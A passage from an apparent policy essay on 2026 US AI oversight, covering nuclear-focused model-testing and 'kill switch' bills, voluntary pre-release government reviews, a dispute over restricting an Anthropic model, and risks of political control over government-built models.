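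The conflict is smaller in the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, which covers only nuclear dangers. Representatives Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. It would set up a testing programme in the NNSA, where staff would check, for example, whether a model produced Restricted Data or helped someone obtain a nuclear weapon. Developers would have to comply if they had spent $2 billion on AI in the past five years or used a very large amount of computing, according to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026). Few people outside the weapons laboratories can recognise a nuclear secret, so it makes sense to give the laboratories this job.

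Neither bill is close to becoming law. In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote, while House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before the elections and President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, but their sponsors could reintroduce them.

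If they do, Congress could use the laboratories' expertise without letting DOE make the final decisions. After 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided on licences itself and paid national laboratories for much of its safety research. An independent AI agency could do the same, provided it had enough experts of its own to question the results. Another current bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security, rather than DOE, order companies to take emergency action against dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

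### Access without ownership

The government has chosen to examine the companies' models without owning them. President Trump's June 2026 order allows companies to give officials access to their most capable models for 30 days before release. Officials would run classified tests and keep the companies' information confidential. The Cairo Review describes the arrangement as voluntary, with no licensing. A White House accord in September was also voluntary.

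A dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 model showed how far the government might go beyond this. The government temporarily restricted access to the model because officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Amazon, which rents computing to AI companies, had reportedly raised the alarm. The Cairo Review's account suggests that officials and companies improvised the decision because nobody had settled who could delay or restrict a model.

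Access has clear advantages over ownership. The government does not have to buy 100,000 GPUs or compete for researchers, and the people who judge a model are not the people who built it. But an agency that tests models may also be a customer for them. The Cairo Review cites reports that the NSA, one of the agencies that the June order put in charge of testing, was using an Anthropic model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. An agency that wants a model for its hacking ability may not be the best judge of whether that ability is too dangerous. It may prefer to keep the model for itself, or to leave weaknesses unrepaired so that it can exploit them.

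President Trump has also shown interest in the government owning shares in the leading AI companies, and the government already has a stake in the chip maker Intel. As a shareholder in AI companies, the government would gain financially whenever it approved one of their models for sale. This would recreate the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest even if no government laboratory trained a model.

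The public also learns little from these confidential 30-day reviews. The Commerce Department published a page about more companies joining its voluntary testing, then took it down. By contrast, the laboratories' open facilities publish the projects they support and often the results. The reviews cannot replace public computing because they give universities and independent safety researchers no such benefit.

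### Political control

Nighohossian's objection about politics would remain even if the government had enough money and staff. Developers have to decide which sources a model should trust and how it should answer contested questions. He warns that these decisions might depend on who was president, with one administration favouring the Wall Street Journal and the next the New York Times. As a small example, federal agencies adopted the term "super intelligence" after the president's September order, and a government model trained to follow official usage would presumably have done the same.

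Private ownership concentrates power too. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Konwinski argues that a few companies should not control all access to frontier AI. He proposes a research commons where universities, companies and public bodies would share frontier-scale computing and the best available models. Sitaraman and Pascal think a public model would be easier to hold to account, because Congress, the courts and the press could scrutinise it. They concede that the government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected Americans' data in bulk, so they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight.

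The laboratories' record suggests that this promise of accountability is optimistic. Overseers have often found problems late, secrecy has kept some criticism from the public, and the president dismissed DOE's Inspector General in 2025. A contractor would put some distance between the White House and a model's developers, but DOE grades the contractor every year and can replace it, and Weinberg also worked for a contractor.

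Publishing a model's data and code would protect better against political interference. Anyone can search the published training data of the Swiss model Apertus for signs of interference and, if they find some, train a different version. A government could do this for a research model, but it would have to keep a model with dangerous abilities secret. The public would then have to trust a few officials and cleared inspectors.

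Political direction matters less for many scientific models, such as those of fusion plasmas, because their results are rarely politically contested. Climate models are an exception. An administration that disliked their forecasts could cut a team's computing time or access to data without changing the model itself.
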